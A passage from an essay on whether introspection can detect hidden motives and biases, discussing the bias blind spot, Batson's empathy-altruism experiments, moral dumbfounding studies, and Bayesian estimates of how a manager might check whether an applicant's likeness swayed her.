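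The blind spot is an awkward measure here because it combines people's ratings of their own bias with their ratings of other people's. In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, people who reasoned better rated themselves as less biased but rated others no differently. In the second, they rated others as more biased but rated themselves no differently. Only the first pattern concerns what people believe about themselves. When the researchers tested people for bias directly, the only link they found was that people with larger blind spots were less biased, which counts against treating a denial of bias as a sign of it.

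Scopelliti and colleagues' last study also goes against the accusers. They gave 297 people nine questions that tested for the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character when the situation would explain it. Some participants had first read a short article about the error and how to avoid it, and others an unrelated article. The training helped people with small blind spots, but it had no significant effect on people whose blind spot scores were above 2.55 (a score of 0 means rating oneself and others as equally biased). The researchers concluded that a large blind spot may make bias harder to reduce.

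Their estimates suggest another explanation, that people with large blind spots may have gained less from the training because they were making fewer errors to begin with. Among people who had read the unrelated article, each additional point of blind spot went with about 14 per cent fewer errors, so on this test the people who thought themselves less biased than others were, if anything, right. Among those who had read the training article, the size of the blind spot made practically no difference.

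These studies give no good reason to treat denial as a sign of bias, and little reason to treat it as a sign of fairness. They usually find almost no relationship between denial and bias, which is what we would expect if m were about equal to 1 − f. Denial is also too common to be strong evidence of bias. About 85 per cent of the 661 people in Scopelliti and colleagues' second study showed a blind spot. If we treat showing one as a denial, then by Bayes' theorem it could raise the probability of a bias by a factor of at most about 1.2.

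People with larger blind spots do give less weight to other people's opinions. In another of the studies, 178 people guessed the weights of 30 household objects from pictures and dimensions. After each guess, they saw what they believed was another participant's estimate and could revise their own. People with blind spots one standard deviation below average moved 22 per cent of the way towards the other estimate, and those one standard deviation above average moved 16 per cent. If people with large blind spots respond the same way to comments on their fairness, a manager who is sure she is less biased than others may be no more biased than they are, but a little harder to correct when she is biased.

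Feeling objective may also make people more biased. In *"I think it, therefore it's true"* (2007), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen led some participants to think of themselves as objective before they evaluated a job applicant. Those participants discriminated more by gender, particularly if they held stereotyped beliefs or the researchers had brought stereotypes to mind. Uhlmann and Cohen think people who feel objective assume that whatever occurs to them is valid, and so act on it more freely. Their result calls for some caution, because many other experiments that tried to change behaviour by subtly bringing an idea to mind have failed when repeated.

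Even if the effect is real, the manager's failure to find anything isn't a sign that the likeness swayed her that afternoon. She searched seven hours after the interview, so any confidence she gained from finding nothing came too late to affect it. But if she feels the next morning that she has checked herself and is fair, she may trust her first impression of the next applicant more than she would have the day before.

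## Can experiments settle what an inward search cannot?

The manager finds no sign that the likeness swayed her. Her colleague replies that she might find none even if it had, and neither can offer new evidence. Two older disputes have the same problem, and researchers have tried to settle both by experiment. In one, people who have helped somebody say they had no selfish motive, and their critics say they had one without knowing it. In the other, people condemn an act but can't say why, and psychologists disagree about whether they have a reason all the same.

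### Is every kind act selfish?

Psychological egoism is the claim that everything people do is ultimately for their own benefit. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) quotes the seventeenth-century moralist La Rochefoucauld, who thought that even "the most disinterested love" was a kind of bargain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retells a story in which Thomas Hobbes gave money to a beggar and, when asked why, said that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it.

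The dispute is about ultimate desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls a desire instrumental if a person has it because she thinks satisfying it will get her something else she wants, and ultimate if she wants the thing for its own sake. Suppose a woman visits a sick neighbour because she wants to cheer him up. An egoist can agree that she wants this, but he insists that she wants it for the sake of something else, such as her own peace of mind or a place in the neighbour's will.

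Egoism is therefore false if a person has even one ultimate desire for something other than her own benefit, even if she has other motives too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* points out that in ordinary speech, people may call an act altruistic only if the helper has no ulterior motive. A visitor who cares about her neighbour and also hopes to inherit his piano would fail that test, but she would still be a counterexample to egoism.

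Joseph Butler, an English bishop, attacked egoism in sermons he published in 1726. He pointed out that people who want revenge want someone else to suffer, a desire that is neither kind nor self-interested. He also answered the argument that kind people help because they enjoy it. A visitor is pleased to see her neighbour smile only because she already wanted him to be happy, so her pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure.

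This is a good reply to anyone who infers from her enjoyment that she acted in order to get it. But in *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson object that it leaves the main question open. Butler's argument shows that she wanted her neighbour to be happy, but not whether she wanted this for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

David Hume argued in 1751 that egoists have to invent implausible motives to explain cases like that of a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child's death releases her from the work. Hume accepted that people hide motives from themselves. A man who has lost a friend and patron may flatter himself that his grief is entirely generous, although he also misses the patronage. But in such cases, Hume said, vanity hides a simple motive. He denied that anyone had ever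 overlooked a motive because it was too intricate to notice, and he thought egoists needed intricate motives to explain grief for a friend who had been no use to the mourner.

Hume was too optimistic about what people notice. The shoppers denied that the position of the stockings had affected them, even though the influence was simple and they had little to be vain about. Some selfish explanations of kindness are also simple, such as the one Hobbes stated in a sentence.

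Sober and Wilson argue that introspection can't decide the matter. The visitor may know that she wants to cheer her neighbour up without knowing whether she wants it for its own sake. If she looks for a further desire and finds none, the egoist will say he expected this, because he never claimed that people could see their ultimate desires. Treating her report as proof assumes that she can see hers, which is the point in dispute. As with the manager, finding a desire does not show what produced it.

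### Changing places with Elaine

The psychologist Daniel Batson thought an experiment could do better than an inward search. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy gives people a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the person they feel it for (Batson and Shaw, *Evidence for Altruism*, 1991). By empathy he meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, as distinct from personal distress, which includes alarm and anxiety.

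Several studies have found that people who feel more empathy are more likely to help. An egoist can easily explain this by suggesting that seeing somebody suffer is unpleasant, especially for a sympathetic person, and that she helps to stop feeling bad. Hobbes explained his own helping this way.

But someone who only wants to stop feeling bad can also leave. Leaving would not satisfy someone who wants the other person's suffering to end. So in an experiment published in 1981, Batson and his colleagues varied how easily people could leave.

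Each of 44 students watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. It was a recording, and Elaine was acting. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The assistant wondered aloud whether the student watching might be willing to take her place, and the experimenter then asked the student whether she would. Some students knew that if they said no they could go home, while others knew that they would have to watch eight more trials.

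People tend to feel more empathy for those they think are like them, so the researchers varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the students, her answers closely matched their own from some weeks earlier, and for the other half they were very different.

| Share who offered to take the shocks | Could leave at once | Had to watch eight more trials |
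|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The students in the first row behaved as if they wanted to stop feeling uncomfortable. Most took the shocks if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but few did if they could leave. The students in the second row helped at a high rate even when they could leave. If they had mainly wanted to end their own distress, many more of them should have left.

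With eleven students in each condition, these percentages stand for 2, 7, 10 and 9 people. The case against the selfish motive also depends on the researchers finding no drop in helping, so it matters whether they could have missed one. If an easy exit had reduced helping by as much in the second row as in the first, from 82 to 36 per cent, the chance that ten or more of the eleven students would still have helped would have been about 3 in 10,000. If it had reduced helping by only 10 points, to 72 per cent, that chance would have been about one in seven, compared with a little under two in five if the exit had made no difference. The experiment is therefore very good evidence that a wish to escape was not these students' main motive, but poor evidence that it played no part.

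Batson's team ran six experiments of this kind and found the same pattern in five. In the other, they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt a lot of empathy tended to leave if they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this result as compatible with altruism, because fear of pain can outweigh a sincere wish to help. That is true, but an egoist would have predicted the same result, so the study favours neither side.

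An egoist can also reply that people who felt for Elaine may have expected to keep thinking about her all evening if they left, as most people would if they had walked away from their own mother in the same position. Only helping would then end their own distress. If so, the experimenters made it easier to leave the laboratory but not to escape the distress, and both theories predict the second row of the table. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this reply by varying how easily people expected to put the victim out of their minds. Those who felt empathy still tended to help when they thought that forgetting would be comparatively easy.

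Other egoists propose that people help because they are afraid of looking bad. In a 1986 experiment, students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student far from home. Some tried to imagine how she felt, while others read the notes as objectively as they could. All then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her. In one condition, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms ensured that nobody would find out about a refusal. In the other, both the experimenter and Janet would know. Empathy made students offer more of their time even when they could have refused in secret.

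A more recent study by William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) raises a doubt about how this experiment worked. They found that telling people to stay objective lowers their empathy, while asking them to imagine someone's feelings may hardly increase it. The original experiment may therefore have compared ordinary sympathy with deliberate detachment. This doesn't help the egoist much, since the more sympathetic group still helped more when nobody was watching. McAuliffe's team also confirmed the link between empathy and helping in 680 people online, with plans registered in advance. This is reassuring because most of the earlier samples were small.

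### Cialdini's rival motives

Robert Cialdini, another social psychologist, suggested in 1987 that sympathetic people help because they are sad. Watching Elaine makes them miserable, and they have learned that good deeds cheer them up. Leaving would not cheer them up, so the experiments that let people leave easily could not rule out this motive.

Cialdini and his colleagues varied the sadness by giving some students unexpected money or praise after they had watched Elaine suffer but before they were asked to help. These students were not unusually helpful. In a second experiment, the researchers persuaded students that a drug (actually a placebo) would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so that nothing they did would improve it. Sympathetic students then helped less.

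Batson's group replied in 1989 with a different test, in which they told some students that they were about to watch a film that would lift their mood. These students didn't need to help Elaine to feel better, but the sympathetic ones still helped. A 1990 study by John Dovidio and colleagues also counts against Cialdini. Their students heard about a young woman with two problems and imagined how she felt about one of them. Sympathy made them more willing to help with that problem in particular. Students who only wanted to cheer themselves up by doing a good deed could have helped with either one.

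In 1997 Cialdini's team proposed that when people feel close to somebody, the boundary between self and other blurs, so that in helping the other person they are partly helping themselves. The team measured this "oneness" by asking people to pick a pair of overlapping circles that represented the relationship, and to say how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. In three studies, oneness accounted for people's willingness to help, and empathy explained nothing further.

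The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that these questions measure what egoism needs. A woman who saves for her old age is acting in her own interest because she and the future pensioner are the same person. But someone who chooses two circles with a large overlap is hardly claiming that she and her friend are the same person. The philosopher Joshua May remarks that if she did believe she existed in two bodies, we would conclude that she was delusional.

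That leaves the statistical finding that empathy had no effect of its own. Batson and colleagues pointed out problems in the method and ran two experiments that avoided them, in which empathy clearly increased helping. Cialdini's argument also has a more general weakness, because his team inferred the effect of oneness from people's ratings and did not vary oneness while holding empathy fixed. Closeness to another person raises both, so it is hard to tell from ratings which one leads people to help.

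### Explanations that nobody has tested

By 2011 Batson had tested his hypothesis against six selfish alternatives and thought none of them, alone or together, could explain the results. He quoted Sherlock Holmes's rule that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. Sober and Wilson thought egoists could still explain the experiments, and defended altruism on evolutionary grounds instead.

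Eliminating rival explanations works only if the list of them is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names several that have not been ruled out. Many people believe that God watches them and punishes unkindness, and they would not expect a sealed envelope to hide a refusal from God. Other people may help because they want to comply with a moral principle or a social norm. They would ultimately want to do the right thing, not to benefit anyone, so they would be neither egoists nor altruists. Some people may also help out of a habit that they formed because helping once brought rewards, and that they now continue without any goal in mind.

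Suppose, with invented figures, that someone initially gives altruism a probability of 0.2 as the explanation of what sympathetic people do. She gives the six selfish motives that Batson tested 0.5 between them, untested selfish motives 0.1, and norms and habits 0.2. If the experiments eliminate the six completely, she has to double the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Altruism and norms and habits each rise to 0.4, which leaves altruism well short of proof, while egoism of any kind falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Batson's research has therefore lowered the probability of egoism more than it has raised that of altruism. It can't go further without a test that separates altruism from a sense of duty.

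### Condemning without a reason

The helpers in these experiments might say that they found no selfish motive. The dispute about moral dumbfounding instead concerns people who say they can find no reason for a judgement they are sure of. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy introduced the term in 2000 for stubbornly maintaining a moral judgement without supporting reasons. They told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who sleep together once while travelling. The story was meant to exclude any harm, so the siblings use two forms of contraception, keep the night a secret, and feel closer afterwards.

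According to Stanley et al. (2019), 80 per cent of the participants at first said this was not OK. An interviewer then countered their reasons one by one. If somebody mentioned inbreeding, for example, he pointed to the contraception. At the end, 68 per cent still condemned the act, and many said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Researchers have found similar reactions to other taboos, such as eating a pet dog.

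Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion usually produces such judgements and that people look for reasons afterwards. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a further finding that he and Björklund described in 2008. When people had to attend to another task at the same time, they were dumbfounded more often, but their judgements stayed the same. If they had been reasoning their way to the judgements, the distraction might have changed the judgements too. But they could have been relying on a long-held belief that takes no effort to apply, such as that incest wrecks families.

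Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most people have a good reason for their disapproval because they don't believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the assurance that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the assurance that the relationship would be unharmed and 20 for the assurance that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to them.

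The researchers then interviewed 28 students much as Haidt had done. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 19 heard the counterarguments, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so by Haidt's standard they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. They gave an average of two reasons from a printed list before the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred, and 0.3 afterwards. He pointed out to 17 of them that they had dropped reasons they still believed, and all 17 agreed that they should not have. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if the story were harmless.

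These students knew their reason but stopped mentioning it. A psychologist who took "I can't explain it" to mean that they had looked for a reason and found none would have been wrong about most of them. The researchers who studied card players made a similar mistake when they asked vague questions and concluded that the players knew nothing about the decks.

In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and his colleagues excluded everyone who doubted that the story was harmless. They also excluded those who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody, since that is a reason too. That left four students who condemned the siblings but had neither reason. The researchers interviewed the four about the inconsistency in their answers, and afterwards only one still fit that description.

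McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that someone can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with his judgement. Their example is Pat, who turns down a swim because changing and drying himself is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have filled the beach anyway, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" He endorses the reason, but he had decided before he heard it. They also object that Royzman's team blamed social pressure for dumbfounded answers, but then used the final interviews to eliminate three of the last four by pressing people to be consistent.

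McHugh and his colleagues tested the point on 110 people, who first said whether they thought breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. After reading the story, they wrote down why they condemned or accepted the act. They then read counterarguments, and 20 of the 110 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The researchers asked them only afterwards whether they believed the act was harmless. Under Royzman's rules, only 14 people qualified for the analysis, and none of them had chosen the "can't think of a reason" answer. McHugh and his colleagues then excluded people only if they had both endorsed one of the two reasons and mentioned it in their own words. This left 52 people, of whom eight were dumbfounded.

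A different result from the same study does more to support their objection. Twenty-two people said that there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, and 12 of these also endorsed one of the reasons for condemning it. Royzman's own figures contain something similar. Of the seven students he interviewed who did not condemn the siblings, five doubted that there would be no bad consequences. Doubting that the act was harmless evidently doesn't always lead people to condemn it, so we can't assume that the doubt explains the judgement of everybody who has it. (The doubt about the relationship in particular separated the two groups better. Nineteen of the 21 who condemned the act had it, and one of the seven who did not.)

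But the stricter rule can also give the wrong result, because people who leave a reason out of a short written answer may still have had it, and people who write one down may be rationalising, like the students who credited the detergent's box for their answer. In a second study, McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people applied the principle about harm consistently in other contexts. Few people mentioned the principle, endorsed it and applied it consistently. Adding this test gives better evidence, though people often apply a principle unevenly even when they sincerely hold it.

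So there are probably some dumbfounded people, but far fewer than the 68 per cent that Haidt's figures suggest. Nobody can say how many, because the two sides mostly compare what people endorse with what they write. A more direct test would vary the suspected reason. Researchers could give different groups versions of the story that make lasting harm more or less believable, check that the readers' beliefs differ accordingly, and see whether condemnation differs too. If condemnation hardly changed, Royzman's explanation in terms of harm would be doubtful, although people could still be condemning the act because they believe incest is wrong in itself.

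### What varying the cause can and cannot establish

The researcher names the influence he suspects, varies it, and compares what people do. Batson and Cialdini used this method to challenge each other's claims, and Nisbett and Wilson used it to show that the word pair "ocean-moon" made students think of Tide. Nobody has to report a motive, so the method doesn't depend on how well people can find their own.

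Experiments have a miss rate too, which depends on how many people take part and how large the influence is. An experiment can also fail because the researcher has not varied what he thinks he has, as in the dispute about whether people can put Elaine out of their minds. Each experiment tests only an influence that somebody thought of. Batson needed separate designs for the wish to escape, the fear of disapproval and sadness, and none of them tests for the fear of God.

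A further limit, which matters more to the manager, is that the experiment could refute egoism without showing which students acted unselfishly. Egoism is a claim about every kind act, so it is false if some of the students helped Elaine for her own sake. A student who wants to know whether she was one of them learns much less. Of the eleven students who could leave at once and to whom Elaine seemed quite unlike themselves, two still helped, and the experiment did not identify their reasons. Similarly, proof that people sometimes act without covert self-love would not tell Kant's trustee whether he had done so.

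Suppose researchers showed 200 managers the same job interview, but for a random half of them, the applicant was played by an actor who resembled someone the manager disliked. In this invented example, 55 of the 100 managers in that half rejected the applicant, compared with 40 of 100 in the other half. If the resemblance never made anyone more favourable, 40 of the 55 would have rejected him anyway, and it changed the decision of the other 15. A manager who knew only that she was one of the 55 should put the probability that the resemblance decided her case at 15 out of 55, or about 0.27.

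Even that figure depends on the assumption. The totals would be the same if the likeness had decided all 55 rejections but had also led 40 managers to say yes who would otherwise have said no, perhaps because they were trying too hard to be fair. That is far-fetched, but a milder version is not, since some people do try to compensate for a dislike. The comparison between the groups therefore shows only that the likeness decided at least 15 of the 55 rejections.

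A manager could use 0.27 as her prior and then update it on her own search. If she misses eight influences in ten, and one time in ten reports an influence that isn't there, finding nothing would lower the probability only to 0.25, so nearly all of what she knew would have come from the experiment. But her prior would then rest on how a likeness affects managers in general, and she may be unusually fair or unusually vindictive. Researchers could find out by giving her dozens of new applicants, some of whom resembled the former colleague, and she could run simpler tests alone. These would measure how often such a likeness sways her, but they couldn't settle whether it did that afternoon, because no one can repeat that interview with an applicant who looks different.

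## How should one search so that finding nothing carries weight?

The manager can't repeat the interview, but if one evening of searching seems too little, she can search again the next day. Whether that helps depends on why she found nothing the first time.

### Why looking again may not help

Suppose once more that the likeness swayed 300 of a thousand managers. Of these, 180 have an even chance of finding the influence each time they look, perhaps by remembering a flash of irritation as the applicant walked in. The other 120 can never find it by looking inward, because it never produced anything they could have noticed. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that no manager reports an influence that wasn't there.

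After one search, 90 of the 180 have found nothing, as have all of the 120 and the 700 managers whom the likeness didn't sway. The probability that a manager who has found nothing was influenced is then 210 out of 910, or 0.23. After five searches, about six of the 180 and all of the 120 have still found nothing, and the probability is 0.15. More searching can't bring it below 120 out of 820, or 0.146. If luck had been the only obstacle for all 300 influenced managers, the probability after five searches would have been 0.013.

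In general, let b be the share of hidden influences that inward search can never find, and q the probability that a single search misses one of the others. After n empty searches without false alarms,

P(hidden influence) = p(b + (1 − b)qⁿ) / (p(b + (1 − b)qⁿ) + 1 − p).

As n grows, qⁿ approaches zero and the probability approaches pb / (pb + 1 − p). Here p is 0.3, b is 0.4 and q is 0.5. If a manager treated her five searches as five independent tests, she would estimate the probability at 0.013 instead of 0.15, and her estimate would be more than ten times too low.

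Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit in police line-ups. They assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time, a figure from earlier experiments, and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. If every line-up were fair, each further witness who agreed would make guilt more certain. But suppose one line-up in a hundred is so biased that nine witnesses in ten pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty, perhaps because nobody else fits the description. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then bring the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. After the first few, each extra witness lowers it, because such complete agreement suggests that the line-up was unfair.

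This can happen to the manager too. Suppose the 120 find nothing because they never accuse themselves of anything, while each of the 700 has a one in ten chance of a false alarm in each search. The probability of an influence falls to 0.22 after three empty searches, then starts to rise, and reaches 0.33 after ten. It rises because more of the 700 have had a false alarm by then, so the 120 make up a larger share of the managers who have found nothing. The example exaggerates this effect, because a manager who didn't accuse herself in one search is less likely than average to do so in the next, so false alarms would not spread through the 700 so quickly.

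The limit is also less strict if the 120 can detect the influence, but only with great difficulty. Gunn and colleagues make the corresponding point about faulty tests. A test that still discriminates slightly will give the right answer if repeated often enough, though this may take a long time. If each of the 120 had a one in fifty chance of finding the influence in each search, and nobody raised false alarms, fifty empty searches would bring the probability down only to about 0.06.

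The manager therefore needs a search that can find what the last one couldn't, or a check that doesn't depend on introspection at all.

### What to ask, and when

The manager can begin by naming the influence she suspects. More of Nisbett and Wilson's students acknowledged the influence of the word pairs when asked about it directly than when asked an open question, though asking directly didn't help the shoppers. Naming it also gives her something definite to look for, and she can write down beforehand what she would expect to remember if the likeness had swayed her, such as disliking the applicant before he had said anything. Writing this down makes it harder for her to decide afterwards that the irritation she remembers doesn't count.

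It is riskier for the manager to ask herself why she rejected the applicant. Wilson and Dunn review experiments in which analysing the reasons for their feelings made people worse at predicting their own behaviour, and made basketball fans worse at predicting results. In another experiment, people who had analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about the quality of a product. Their explanation is that people adopt whatever attitude their stated reasons support, even if those weren't their real reasons. If the manager spends the evening listing what was wrong with the applicant's answers, she may end up thinking worse of them than she did at the interview. It would be safer to go through the interview in order, asking herself what happened next and how she felt, as in the guided interviews that helped students notice swapped photographs.

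First reactions may also be more informative than considered ones. People tend to prefer the letters in their own names, and psychologists use this preference as an indirect measure of how much people like themselves. Wilson and Dunn report a study in which the preference matched people's descriptions of themselves only when they gave the descriptions quickly or while distracted. When people considered their reasons for liking a letter, the preference disappeared. The manager could therefore note how she feels about an applicant as he sits down. People who attended to their reactions to photographs were also better at predicting their scores on implicit tests. However, Wilson and Dunn mention another interpretation of some of the older research on attending to feelings, which is that looking inward may make people try harder to act consistently with the attitudes they profess, without making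 them more aware of what they feel.

She can no longer watch her reactions to this applicant, but she can imagine interviewing a different man who gives the same answers in the same words, and ask herself whether she would have turned him down. The closest evidence that this might work comes from Schultheiss and Brunstein, whom Wilson and Dunn cite. For instance, before playing a competitive video game, some people listened to a detailed description of the situation and imagined how they would feel in it. Their stated motives then matched their implicit motives, which psychologists infer from the stories people make up about photographs. The two were unrelated among people who hadn't done the exercise.

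This is only suggestive, because those people imagined something that was about to happen to them, whereas the manager would change one detail of something that had already happened. She could easily picture the other man, feel nothing in particular, and base her answer on her opinion of herself. She might learn more by imagining several men in turn, including some she likes, and noticing whether her answers sound less vague.

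### Finding out one's own miss rate

These methods are of little use to her unless she knows how often she misses an influence while using them. She can estimate this by searching for influences that someone else already knows are there. *Blinding curiosity* (Fath, Larrick and Soll, 2018) describes an effect that would suit such a test. People estimated the attractiveness rating of a painting, and 60.4 per cent chose to learn the artist's name first. Those who did gave higher estimates, but only if the name was famous.

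Suppose the manager marks forty unsigned paintings. Some weeks later a friend puts famous names on twenty of them and obscure names on the rest, and the manager marks them all again. Her mark rises for fourteen of the paintings with famous names and four of those with obscure ones. About four in twenty would have risen anyway, so the famous names probably raised her marks for about ten paintings. After each painting she says whether the name affected her mark. She says yes for seven of the famous names and four of the obscure ones.

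The four are false alarms, a rate of 0.2. At that rate, about two of the seven are also false alarms, so she detected about five of ten influences, and her miss rate is about 0.5. These figures are rough, since a few different answers would change them a lot. They also assume that an obscure name never affects her and that a famous one never puts her off.

A more serious problem in applying them to the interview is that the manager would be ashamed of rejecting a man for his face, but not of being impressed by a famous painter, so her miss rate for the likeness may well be higher. Still, if she does badly, she learns that she has little reason to trust what she remembers of an interview seven hours ago, since she can't tell when a signature has swayed her even minutes afterward.

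### What her behaviour and her colleagues can add

Wilson and Dunn think people may gain most from observing their own behaviour. The manager could look through her files for earlier applicants who resembled her former colleague, and compare her marks with those given by the colleague who sat in on the interviews.

The manager should let somebody else pick out the applicants, because she may unintentionally leave out the awkward cases. She also has to allow for other differences between the applicants. *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) describes résumé experiments in which employers received identical applications under different names. Those with white-sounding names got more replies than those with African American-sounding ones, and the name must have been responsible because nothing else differed. The manager's files contain no such pairs, so if her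 look-alikes did badly, they may have been weaker applicants. Comparing her marks with her colleague's partly addresses this, because he heard the same answers, but he may have dislikes of his own.

The manager can also ask people who have watched her. In studies that Wilson and Dunn cite, people's friends often agreed with each other about someone's personality while disagreeing with the person herself, and in some of the studies the friends predicted her behaviour better than she did. But people are poor at detecting when others see them differently, because they tend to assume that everyone sees them as they see themselves, and because others often hide a bad opinion out of politeness. So the manager should ask her colleague directly rather than rely on her impression that he thinks her fair. Her question shouldn't reveal which answer she hopes for. She could ask, "Did I treat any of this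 week's applicants differently from the others?" If she asks, "I wasn't unfair to anyone, was I?", he will probably say no whatever he saw.

If he does report something, he isn't necessarily right. He may have seen her frown and not known that she had a headache.

### Noticing an influence and removing it

Someone whose search finds a bias may still not know how to correct for it. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) used the term "mental contamination" for cases in which a mental process that people are unaware of or can't control gives them a judgement they don't want. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives an example that resembles the manager's case. A law partner called Ms. Green finds a young African American lawyer arrogant at his interview and argues against hiring him, then wonders whether his race affected her impression. According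 to the paper, she can't easily tell whether her judgement was contaminated, and wouldn't know how to correct it if it was.

Wilson and Brekke's 1994 article, which Econlib (2010) quotes, reviewed experiments in which researchers warned people about a biasing influence. The bias disappeared in some experiments, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have been led to think about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but those who realise this has happened often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the influence. To correct a judgement properly, a person needs to know how large the influence was and in which direction it worked, and she can notice it without knowing either. If the manager adds a mark to the applicant's score to make up for the likeness, she is guessing, and could easily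 be unfair to the other applicants.

Judges often have to disregard things they know. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave judges imaginary cases containing information they weren't allowed to use, such as the sexual history of an alleged rape victim or a conversation between a client and his lawyer. The information often influenced their decisions, even when they had just ruled it inadmissible. They did better in some cases, managing to ignore what the police had found in a search when deciding whether the police had had sufficient grounds to make it.

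Wistrich and colleagues give several reasons why disregarding information is difficult. A person may not want to disregard it, especially if she thinks it is relevant. Trying not to think about it may also make her think about it more often. When researchers told students not to think of a white bear, the students thought of one more than once a minute. What she has learned also affects how she interprets whatever comes next. If the likeness made the manager expect evasiveness, she heard the answers as evasive at the time, and forgetting the likeness now won't change how she heard them.

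For these reasons it is safer to keep suspect information away from the person judging. Fath gives the example of American orchestras. Until the middle of the twentieth century, women made up under 10 per cent of the players in the leading orchestras. In the 1960s most of the top orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen, and by the mid-1990s women made up about a quarter of the players in the top five and about half of the new ones. The screen may not explain all of this, since women's careers were changing in many other ways, but a judge who can't see a player doesn't have to correct for the player's sex.

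The order in which people learn things also matters. Fath advises evaluating a new piece of work before looking at anything else about the person who produced it. A teacher who knows that a pupil got a high multiple-choice score may read an unclear sentence in his essay more generously. The score is relevant to the final grade, but she should add it after marking the essay, or it will count twice. For her next vacancy, the manager could ask applicants to answer the main questions in writing, then mark their answers before she meets any of them.

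The manager may still want to see potentially biasing facts. Fath found that people often choose to see information that could bias them, even while admitting that they shouldn't. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2022) give curiosity as one reason in *Blinding curiosity*. In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) asked people with hiring experience which facts about applicants they wanted to receive. Participants chose potentially biasing facts less often when deciding what others should see than when deciding for themselves. The manager could therefore decide what she would let another interviewer see, and follow the same rule.

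### Suspicion can produce its own evidence

A person who searches harder will find more, and some of it won't be true. In an experiment by Stuart Valins that Wilson and Dunn describe, men looked at pictures of women while listening to a recording they believed was their own heartbeat. When it sped up, they concluded that they especially liked the picture in front of them. They had inferred a preference from false evidence, which Wilson calls self-fabrication. He distinguishes it from self-revelation, in which someone infers a state that really was there. Most experiments have demonstrated fabrication, but mainly because researchers can induce a false belief much more easily than they can find people with a real attitude they don't know about. So we can't conclude from these experiments which is more common.

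Suspecting oneself of something shameful may have a similar effect. The manager recalls that her shoulders were tense during the interview and takes this as a sign of dislike, although she may have been tense all day. If she is already in a low mood, going over the matter repeatedly is likely to bring up other unflattering memories, as Wilson and Dunn say rumination does. A friend who keeps asking, "Are you sure it wasn't his face?" may also lead her to remember a hostility she never felt.

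False alarms make both possible results less informative. With a prior of 0.3, a miss rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, finding an influence raises its probability to 0.68, and finding none lowers it to 0.19. If suspicion makes the search more unpleasant and raises the false-alarm rate to 0.4, but doesn't help her detect real influences, the figures become 0.35 and 0.26, both much closer to the prior.

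A search is better if it makes real influences easier for a person to find without encouraging her to accuse herself. Asking what happened next does this better than asking what she is hiding. It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a finding, so that she doesn't treat a tense memory she hadn't listed as a confession. If she finds something, she should check further, just as she would if she had found nothing.

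### The manager checks herself

Suppose the manager applies these steps to the applicant she turned down. The figures are again invented, but they show what each step could contribute.

She starts with her files, from which a friend who knew the former colleague picks out six earlier applicants who resembled him. She usually marks slightly more harshly than the man who sits in with her, so she counts how many of the six had a wider gap than usual between the two marks. Three did, which is what chance would produce.

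This changes her prior. Suppose half of all managers are easily swayed, and such a likeness affects half of their judgements but only one in ten of the other managers' judgements, so the average is still 0.3. If a swayed manager always marks lower than usual, easily swayed managers would show a wider gap for about 75 per cent of such applicants, and the others for 55 per cent. A wider gap for three out of six is more typical of the others, so the probability that she is easily swayed falls from 0.5 to 0.30, and the probability that the likeness swayed her this time falls to 0.22.

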